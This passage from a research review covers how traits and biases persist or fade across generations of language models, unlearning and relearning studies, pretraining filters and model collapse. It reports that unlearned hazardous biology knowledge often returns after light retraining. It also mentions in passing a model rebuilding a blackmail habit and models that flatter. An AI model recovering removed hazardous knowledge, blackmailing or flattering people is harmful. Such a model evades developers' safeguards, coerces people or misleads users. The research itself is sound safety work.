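Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows in both kinds of lineage, and more strongly in continued ones. The figures for human openings support this, but with new biographies the continued lineage ended with about as much bias as it started with. By then, its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, roughly what guessing would achieve, so the bias may have shrunk because the model was losing its abilities. With human openings, the restarted lineage gained almost all of its bias in the first round and then fluctuated, which looks more like a quick shift to a new level than compounding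 growth.

Political slant grew over more generations in an older model. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-, center- and right-leaning outlets. They then trained each later generation on articles written by the previous one. A classifier labeled 46.8% of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised this share to 53.7%, and it peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation before leveling off. When the researchers mixed a random tenth of the real articles into each generation's data, the share was 41.9% at generation ten.

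The choice of sampling method may explain some of the growth. GPT-2 always wrote the most probable next word, which can turn a slight leaning into a dominant one, as also happens with learners that always pick the most probable hypothesis. Wang and colleagues found in simulations published in 2025 that bias can also grow without any sampling error. The later articles were repetitive and often incoherent, so the classifier's labels for them are less reliable, because it was trained on human journalism.

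### The missing test of convergence

None of these studies started lineages both above and below the base model's rate to see whether they would meet, as attraction theory predicts. The owl experiment couldn't do so because the base model's rate was zero, so no lineage could start below it. Roe and colleagues started lineages at several strengths of each trait, but they always trained the first model to show more of the trait.

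Wang and colleagues came closer by running another lineage that began with only center-leaning articles. Its share of center-leaning articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, and mixing in some of the original articles didn't prevent the rise. In the lineage that began with balanced articles, the share stayed near 35%. The gap between the lineages grew from about 38 points to 53. This is evidence against a single end point, at least over ten generations of GPT-2 with this sampling method.

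*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports contrary evidence from two sets of restarted Llama 2 lineages, one begun with natural text and the other with artificially regular text. The researchers measured how closely differences in sentence structure tracked differences in meaning. The two sets started at 0.41 and 0.52 and reached 0.31 and 0.33 after ten generations, so less than a fifth of the original gap remained, equivalent to keeping about 84% of it each generation. The researchers interpret this as convergence to a shared prior. But both scores rose until the third generation and then fell well below their starting values, so the lineages may have been deteriorating together rather than settling at a stable value. The scores also measure the structure of language, which may behave differently from a trait such as flattery.

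A proper test would use a behavior that the untreated model shows about half the time, perhaps bold formatting or presenting both sides of an issue. Researchers could train one teacher to show it in 90% of answers and another in 10%, then restart every generation from the same base model. After ten generations, the 80-point gap would shrink to 28 if each generation kept 90% of it, but only to 65 if each kept 98%. Researchers would need several lineages from each starting point, and controls that start from an untreated teacher. They should also vary the random seed used in sampling, because Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that reusing one seed for every answer in every generation can make a single phrase take over a restarted lineage, which a researcher could mistake for an attractor.

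Repeating the test with more data per generation would help distinguish slow convergence from lasting differences. If the extra data both slows convergence and changes where the lineages converge, the training procedure helps determine their final behavior.

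## Behaviors and knowledge that return after unlearning

A trait can fade from a lineage by accident, as the owl preference did, but developers also try to remove traits and knowledge from finished models on purpose, through training called unlearning. Further training often brings back what unlearning seemed to remove, sometimes within a few dozen steps. The weights may still contain it after unlearning, or the model may tend to develop it regardless of its training history. It would be an attractor only in the second case.

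### How unlearning works

Unlearning grew out of European privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A trained model has no separate record of a person's data to delete. Training a new model without the data would work but usually costs too much, so researchers adjust the existing model. They use a *forget set* of examples to remove and a *retain set* of examples that the model should still handle well.

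Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three common methods. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set by minimizing

L = −L_forget + L_retain,

where each L on the right is the model's prediction error on that set. Maximum entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget texts. Representation misdirection works on the activations, pushing those that forget texts produce toward a random direction and keeping the others close to their original values.

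These methods can look successful. Lee and colleagues taught a small model arithmetic, then used maximum entropy to remove multiplication and division. Accuracy on those problems fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 88% to 80%.

A model can score low for reasons other than ignorance, though. Another of their models had learned English and Korean, and gradient difference raised its error on Korean text from 3.5 to 35. Giving every token equal probability would produce an error of about 12, so the model was assigning the correct tokens far less probability than random guessing would.

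To define real erasure, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949. If unlearning had erased the date, the final weights would be the same in both cases, apart from the random variation of training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other.

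*Position* (2026) applies a related standard, the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Teaching a model to refuse, overwriting an answer and making a phrase less probable do not aim to reproduce that model, so they would not count as unlearning under this standard. A model retrained without the forget set might still sometimes give a "forgotten" answer, because other documents contain or imply it, so complete silence on a subject does not prove erasure.

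Output tests also cannot show whether unlearning deleted material or only suppressed it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) identify internal features linked to the forgotten material and strengthen them while the model runs, without retraining. If the material returns, unlearning only suppressed it. They found retained information that output tests had missed, much as the activation probe detected an owl preference too weak to show in the answers.

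### Testing by relearning

A relearning test briefly retrains a model after unlearning and measures how much of the targeted knowledge returns. The retraining data must not contain the test answers, or the model may be learning them again. A fair test also applies the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge, because practice with the question format alone can raise scores.

An early study, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (January 2024), met neither condition. Lo, Cohen and Barez trained the small model DistilBERT to pick out names in text, ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, and disabled the top half. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. The model's representation of place names had moved to earlier layers, partly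 into neurons that had already responded to similar words.

The retraining used the original task, so the result shows that a damaged network can quickly rebuild an ability, but not that the ability had stayed hidden in it. In another model, DistilGPT2, disabling random neurons did more harm than disabling the place-name neurons, so the highest-ranked neurons were evidently not always the ones that mattered most.

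Later that year, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, kept the answers out of the retraining data. They trained Llama 2 on Harry Potter material and then made it unlearn that material. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model's answer was "Hermione Granger" before unlearning and "Emily" afterward. They then removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from a set of passages and retrained the model on what was left, and its answer was "Hermione Granger" again. After light unlearning, this retraining recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

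Hazardous knowledge came back in the same way. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge model rated one model's answers 5.92 before unlearning and 1.67 after. Retraining on general background information, with no direct answers to the test questions, raised the rating to 5.2.

Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes individual words less probable but leaves the links between them intact. To test this, they had a model memorize lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the lists until it no longer produced the pair. They then retrained it on the opening part of each list, ending at "Anthony", so the retraining data never included "Mark". The table shows how often the pair returned, by how many times it occurred in the original data.

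| Retraining steps | Pair occurred once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The more often the two names had occurred together, the more reliably one brought back the other. Less relevant text restored the pair less often, with lists of women's names doing so in 20% of cases and gibberish in 9%.

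Topical relevance may matter less than these results suggest. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining text revives forgotten material mainly when its sentences are similar in form to those in the forget set. Forget sets often repeat a few sentence patterns, and varying them suppressed the return and made forgetting faster. Perhaps unlearning on uniform examples partly teaches a model not to answer questions of a certain form, and retraining on that form reverses that effect.

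### Recovering facts from other facts

Deeb and Roger designed a stricter test in October 2024. They made Llama 3 unlearn a set of facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. Then they retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the facts are independent, any improvement on those 157 beyond what practice explains must come from information still in the weights.

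For facts learned in pretraining, models unlearned with any of the three methods tested regained at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Much of the knowledge also returned when the researchers unlearned aggressively enough to harm the model's other abilities.

The 88% somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. The questions had four options, so a model with no knowledge would get about 25% right by guessing. If the original model scored 65% and the retrained one 57%, the ratio would be 88%, but only 80% of the original's advantage over guessing would have returned.

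The results were different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning it on random names and birth years, then tried to remove with three unlearning methods. For two of the methods, retraining brought back less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods had left little that the test could recover. With the third method, representation misdirection, most of the birthdays came back.

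A separate experiment showed that the test can detect hidden birthdays. The researchers stored birthdays in the first half of the model's layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on others brought it back to 83%. The low recovery in the main experiment therefore probably means the information was removed, although the test could miss information hidden in some other way.

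Unlearning may therefore work better on what a model learned recently than on what it learned in pretraining. If so, a habit learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples should be easier to erase than one that appears throughout the pretraining text. But results from one set of birthdays are not enough to establish this for habits.

Recovery is also often partial. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses unlearning to create a model that can play a beginner, then has a coach model teach it. The beginner model improved but did not return to its original level, and it fell further short when the researchers had removed 30 to 50% of the material.

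The unlearning method affects how quickly knowledge returns, even when models score about the same before retraining. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) took models unlearned with several methods, all with about 40% accuracy on the same hazardous-knowledge test, and retrained each one on the subject. The paper's own method slowed recovery, but its models still regained much of the knowledge, which the paper describes as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

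*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that resistance to relearning depends less on how far unlearning moves the weights from their original values than on whether it changes the weights used for the forgotten material and spares those used for everything else. Moving the weights further has been proposed as a remedy, but the paper finds distance alone a poor guide because random damage also moves the weights a long way.

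### Drift back toward pretraining

Relearning studies usually retrain a model on data related to what it lost. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their pretrained behavior when trained further. It calls this tendency elasticity and attributes it to the amount of data used to train each behavior.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so its compression of a dataset measures how well it has learned that dataset. Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining set D₁ and a small fine-tuning set D₂, and a little new data then disturbs it. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the resulting losses of fit to the two sets. Under the theorem's assumptions, the ratio of these losses is of the order

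Δ₂/Δ₁ ~ |D₁|/|D₂|,

where the bars stand for size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the fine-tuning set worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that a model learns all three datasets together, but developers train in stages, and later data can have more influence. It also assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, which the researchers name as its main theoretical limitation. The data-volume argument is therefore a reason to expect drift, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect in a real model.

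In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but they became less positive faster and ended up more negative. The decline was sharp at first and then slowed. The drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

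They also trained successive snapshots of a model, taken during fine-tuning, to match each other's answers. Training the later snapshot to match the earlier one's answers gave a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny.

The film reviews are limited evidence of a return to pretraining, because a model that just followed its latest data would also become more negative when trained on negative reviews. The slowdown fits the theory, but many kinds of training slow down after a quick start. Training on neutral text, such as recipes, would be a clearer test of whether the models drift back on their own, because it would not teach them to be negative.

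Fine-tuning a large Qwen model on English answers to prompts that asked for English made it answer in English even when a later prompt asked for Spanish. But fine-tuning it on Spanish answers to prompts that asked for Spanish did not stop it from answering in English on request. The model that wrote the English answers did not ignore requests for Spanish, so Qwen did not copy the habit from it.

A single pair of languages is weak evidence about the cause. Qwen probably saw far more English than Spanish in pretraining, which would fit the data-volume argument, but small changes of wording reversed the outcome in similar tests. Training the model to mention plants made it ignore requests to mention animals, whereas training it to mention elephants did not make it ignore requests to mention cats.

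### Matching outputs with different weights

In all these experiments, the model keeps weights shaped by what it was supposed to forget. Lee and colleagues tested how much those weights matter by building models that behave almost identically but have different training histories.

They trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. The English-only model served as the ideal result of unlearning Korean, since it had never been trained on it. They then distilled this model into two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. They trained both students until their next-token probabilities closely matched the English-only model's on both English and Korean text.

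By any test of its outputs, the bilingual model had now unlearned Korean perfectly. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the student that started as the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The student that started with random weights was about as slow as the English-only teacher. A parallel experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

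The two students had the same teacher and ended with nearly the same behavior, so the difference in relearning must come from their initial weights. Training a model to match the outputs of a model that lacks certain knowledge is therefore not enough to remove that knowledge.

Developers rarely have an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed Korean or multiplication with each of the three methods and distilled the resulting model into a student with random weights. These students relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The students still trained on Korean text and multiplication problems, but their targets were the suppressed teacher's uninformative predictions.

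The teacher has to have forgotten the target material while retaining its other knowledge. In arithmetic, distillation helped less when the teacher had been unlearned with representation misdirection, which left it with 6.8% accuracy on the operations it was meant to forget and only 62% on the others. *DUET* (2026) reports a similar problem with a teacher that aggressive unlearning had badly damaged. The student trained on it lost general knowledge and also forgot the target material poorly.

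### Resetting part of a model

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested partial resets. Their method, UNDO, shrinks the suppressed model's weights and adds random noise:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN.

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets the noise strength, and α runs from 0 (no reset) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each old weight shrinks to 40% of its value and the noise shrinks to 6% of its original size. Distillation then repairs the damaged copy, with the suppressed model as the teacher.

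Larger resets made relearning slower but took more computing to repair. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the reset size, α, and even a reset of 0.2 helped. Arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO made models about as resistant as new models trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computing.

The steady effect of α suggests that the returning knowledge comes at least partly from information left in the old weights. If it came only from a tendency that all networks share, removing more of those weights should make little difference.

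The result was less clear-cut in Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic model. A reset of 0.25 slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered a general knowledge score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that too little repair caused this, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining used.

Unlearning through distillation has also mostly withstood retraining in models that handle images. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), retraining on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on that data only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

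### Leaving the material out of pretraining

The surest way to keep unwanted knowledge from remaining in a model's weights is never to train the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first filtered out documents related to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, with no visible loss of general abilities.

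The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted subjects. A filtered model could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

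O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a collection of biology papers to contain false information, and added these versions to some models' training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, even though replacing answers had worked better than deleting them in the Gemini experiments. Further training on the false documents often raised the test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about biology to guess better. The two cases differ in that a model without specialist facts has little to rebuild them from, whereas a Gemini student could rebuild a habit such as blackmail from role-play in other answers.

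That difference may limit what pretraining filters can do about traits. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They propose that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no special knowledge. Flattery would be a general tendency too. A developer could hardly remove every compliment from human writing, as they could every document about a particular virus.

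### What a return would prove

A behavior that returns after unlearning in the same weights was probably never fully removed, so its return is weak evidence of an attractor. If the behavior were an attractor, models that never had it should also develop it.

Suppose a developer suppresses the lighthouse habit until it appears in 2 of every 100 answers, then distills the suppressed model into a student with fresh weights. A second fresh student learns from a teacher that never had the habit. The developer then trains the suppressed model and both students on the same cookery answers. The table gives invented rates of lighthouse answers per 100 under three explanations.

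| Model after cookery training | The old weights hold the habit | The teacher's answers also carry it | The habit is an attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fresh student of the suppressed model | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Fresh student of a teacher without the habit | 2 | 2 | 30 |

The second student is needed because a teacher can pass on more than its answers appear to contain. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the answers may have strengthened an existing ability rather than taught a new one. A suppressed habit might spread in the same way between models that share a base. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized students shared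 no starting weights with their teachers, so this route is less likely in their experiments.

Their results match the first column, since Korean returned quickly only in the old weights. This is unsurprising, because no student could learn Korean from English text. Flattery is a better candidate for an attractor, since the human writing that models learn from contains plenty of it.

The student's starting weights also matter for such a trait. A student with random weights learns only from the distillation data, while a fresh copy of a pretrained base model already has tendencies from pretraining. If flattery returned in the pretrained student but not in the random one, even with teachers that never flattered, the attractor would come from the base model's pretraining.

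## Loss of variety in models trained on their own output

A trait such as flattery might persist simply because it is common. When each model in a lineage is trained only on the previous model's output, rare content tends to disappear, and content that was common at the start makes up a growing share of what remains. This loss of variety is the early stage of model collapse. It can make models appear to converge on a shared tendency even when they have no such tendency.

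### The simplest case

The process is easier to see with a normal distribution than with a language model. The first generation is n numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each later generation is n new numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) are calculated from the previous generation's numbers. This corresponds to training each model only on its predecessor's output.

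The mean of a sample lies in the middle of that sample, so the numbers are slightly closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. The fitted variance therefore comes out too small:

expected fitted variance = (1 − 1/n) × previous variance.

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the expected variance, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, 99% is left after 100 rounds.

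Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in every run still shrinks to zero. The average stays constant only because a few runs have very large variances for a while.

In 25 plotted runs with n = 100, the spread vanished each time, but the means settled at different values. Without the correction, the end points of many runs would vary as much as the original numbers did, so the variety lost within each run reappears as differences between runs.

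### Why rare content goes first

Suppose a phrase occurs once in a large dataset and a model trained on it reproduces every frequency exactly. A dataset of the same size sampled from that model will contain the phrase once on average, but has a 37% chance of not containing it at all. If the phrase is missing, a model that learns only from the new dataset can't bring it back.

In Suresh and colleagues' analysis, a phrase that occurs λ times in the original data has a probability of about 1 − e^(−λg) of surviving k generations, where g falls from 1 in the first generation to roughly 2/k in later ones. The table applies this formula.

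| Occurrences in the original data | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

A larger dataset therefore protects a phrase only if the phrase occurs in it more often. Similarly, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that a model learns which word comes next in a particular context, and even a huge dataset may contain few examples of any one context.

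Real language models give some probability to text they have never seen, so a lost phrase can return. But developers often sample at a low temperature, which removes rare content faster than chance alone would. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises each next-token probability to the power 1.25 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two phrasings start with shares of 60% and 40%, the first rises to 62% after one generation and 98% after ten, even if each new model reproduces its training data exactly.

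*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* measured the order in which sentence constructions were lost in restarted lineages of Llama 2, with 50,000 passages per generation sampled at that temperature. The researchers tracked 50 constructions and measured their variety by entropy, which is highest when all the constructions are equally common. After ten generations, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common quarter 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "it was Mary who left" were among the first to disappear, while plain subject-verb-object sentences lasted.

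### From the founding experiment to a remedy

Shumailov and colleagues circulated the founding language-model experiment in 2023 and published their work on collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text and then trained later generations on the output of earlier ones. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' error in predicting human text rose at first, then fell back and leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. It also reports that later models wrote more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some text that the original would never have produced.

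The second change shows that collapse involves more than lost variety. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues proposed. The first, and the only one in the bell-curve example, is that a finite sample misses rare content. The other two are that a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and that training may not find the best approximation the model could represent.

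In that experiment, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also tested keeping the old data and adding each generation's output to it. They pretrained small models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and started every generation from new random weights. Prediction error rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

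Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so another series used a dataset that grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. The error still rose, though more slowly, so the protection came partly from the old data and not just from the larger dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so keeping a fixed source of data protected the models even though that data was itself model-generated.

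Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which each generation fits a line to data that the previous fit produced. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same squared error. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data at generation i, so its random errors move the fit 1/i as far and add 1/i² as much squared error. These additions sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives approximate errors as multiples of the first model's.

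| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a growing dataset | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Accumulation limits the damage, but according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the final model still performs worse than one trained only on real data. Rare details can also disappear while the average error stays low. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. Later faces still varied in gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

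### How serious the problem is

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation study, annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some definitions are based on rising error and others on lost variety, so researchers can disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In one study of an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising.

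They also argue that the most alarming results depend on replacing all the data, which is unrealistic because existing text stays online after a model is trained. In a simple model of word frequencies, the expected time until only one word is left grows with the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

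That calculation is a poor guide to rare content, which can vanish long before everything else does. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues accept this and expect real but uncommon content to disappear, at an unknown rate. They consider the loss of diversity a more realistic concern than models becoming useless.

Researchers still disagree about how much human data a developer needs. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no such degradation in one round of large-scale pretraining when the synthetic data was existing text rephrased by a model. Synthetic textbooks did produce patterns typical of collapse. Perhaps rephrasing does less harm because each passage keeps the content of a human document, including rare facts that a model writing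 a textbook would leave out.

Indirect access to human data may be enough to prevent collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that train on one another's output. A model trained entirely on synthetic data avoids collapse if its teacher learns only from stable sources, but any model that draws on an unstable source, even through other models, collapses.

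By August 2026, the usual advice was to keep some human data in every generation. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also advise developers to avoid very low temperatures, record where synthetic text came from, and return to an earlier model if performance on rare cases falls. They suggest using 60% to 90% synthetic data for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for following instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These figures are best read as rules of thumb, because the review gives no experiments that establish them.

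Xie and Hu distinguish collapse, which always makes a model worse, from the transmission of a trait, which may be harmless. They call for research on whether traits persist through repeated distillation, and the owl lineages provide early evidence on this question. Collapse could eliminate a rare trait along with other rare content, or make a trait that already appears in most answers nearly universal.

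### What remains when variety shrinks

Common wording and ordinary sentence structure are the most likely to survive. Majority opinions are also likely to survive if chance alone decides, because a view found in 90% of the data eventually becomes the only one left in about 90% of lineages.

Studies of bias show that actual lineages don't always follow the majority. Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 lineage moved to the political right even though its original articles were balanced and so had no majority to preserve. Proskurina and colleagues found that gender gaps grew in some lineages but hardly changed in another, so shrinking variety does not strengthen every bias.

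Separately trained models also give similar answers when many different answers would do. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. They converted each answer to a vector representing its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. For 79% of requests, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto word for word when asked for one about wealth and self-help.

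For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison exaggerates the sameness, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after correcting for shared topic and vocabulary.

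When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, as did 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the models in the original study. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

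Changing the prompt increased variety. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that a language model could classify by main idea, but only about 35% when the prompt described the model as a poet who avoids clichés. However, more answers became hard to classify, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Still, the models could evidently produce less common answers that they seldom gave to an ordinary prompt. If those answers had disappeared from a lineage's training data, a new prompt might not bring them back.

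### Three causes of sameness

Sampling loss, shared training data and similar reward models can each make answers more alike, but they affect separate lineages differently.

Sampling loss by itself narrows each lineage without making separate lineages more alike on average. Suppose human writers compare time to a river 60% of the time and to a thief 40% of the time, and two lineages start from those shares. An answer from one initially matches an answer from the other with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. After total collapse, each lineage gives only one answer, and the chance that both give the same one is still 52%. Any rise in average agreement between lineages must therefore have another cause. One could be a low temperature, which pushes every lineage toward the answer that was more common at the start.

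Shared training data can make models agree without repeated training. Two models that learn from the same human writing will both favor river metaphors from the first generation. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that companies may use the same data pipelines or train on text from the same models, but they do not establish the cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources makes the resulting model more fragile.

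Developers also train models to earn high scores from reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore favor one of several good answers even when people have no shared preference for it. If five good answers start at 20% each and one is favored in 55% of its comparisons with the others, it reaches 90% after about 36 rounds of selection. Two companies' models would end up with the same answer if their reward models both favored it, but these results don't show whether reward models share such preferences.

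| Cause | Effect within a lineage | Effect between lineages | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling loss | Variety shrinks over the generations | No more alike on average | Increase the number of samples per generation |
| Shared training data | Variety need not shrink | Alike from the start | Pretrain models on separate collections of text |
| Similar reward models | Variety shrinks as selection continues | More alike over time | Train copies of one model with different reward models |

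The available comparisons of finished models cannot separate these causes, because such models may share both data and methods of selection.

### Why collapse is not always attraction

Sampling loss can leave a lineage with one answer without an attractor. In attraction theory, lineages with the same leanings approach the same form even if they start differently. Under sampling loss, the final answer depends on chance and on how common each answer was at the start. Seddik and colleagues prove that, in the simplest model of a language, the chance of a lineage ending on a given word equals that word's original share.

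If three words start with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, about 60 out of 100 lineages will end with only the first word, 30 with only the second and 10 with only the third. Reversing the starting shares would reverse these results. With 1,000 samples per generation, the average lineage takes at least 810 generations to be left with one word.

The average share of each word across many lineages never changes, so any initial difference between two groups of lineages persists indefinitely. Average retention is therefore 1, the same as for a perfect replicator, even though each lineage eventually loses all its variety by chance. Biologists use the same mathematics to describe genetic drift.

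A low temperature makes the end point more predictable, but it still depends on the starting point. At a temperature of 0.8, a phrasing that begins at 60% rises to 98% in ten generations, while one that begins at 40% falls to 2%. Two lineages that start on opposite sides of 50% therefore move apart. If both were drawn toward a single form, they would move closer together.

A rare form that repeatedly replaces a common one would be stronger evidence of attraction. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports a possible example in irregular verbs. By the third generation, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", although "wrung" is much more common in human writing. Neither sampling loss nor a low temperature should favor the rarer form. Regular forms also gained ground in German and Turkish, which suggests that the models favor regular grammar. A test could start some lineages with mostly regular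 verbs and others with mostly irregular ones. If the models share this preference, both groups should reach the same mixture.

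## Recurring habits in released models

Researchers built the lineages described so far, mostly from small models and with at most tens of thousands of examples per generation. Commercial models learn from far more data and go through more stages of training, so their habits show what happens at full scale. The causes of these habits are harder to establish because companies rarely retrain a model with one step left out, they keep most of their training data secret, and they choose which problems to disclose.

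### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record of a habit that grew from one released model to the next. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Increases of this size can still leave a word rare, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

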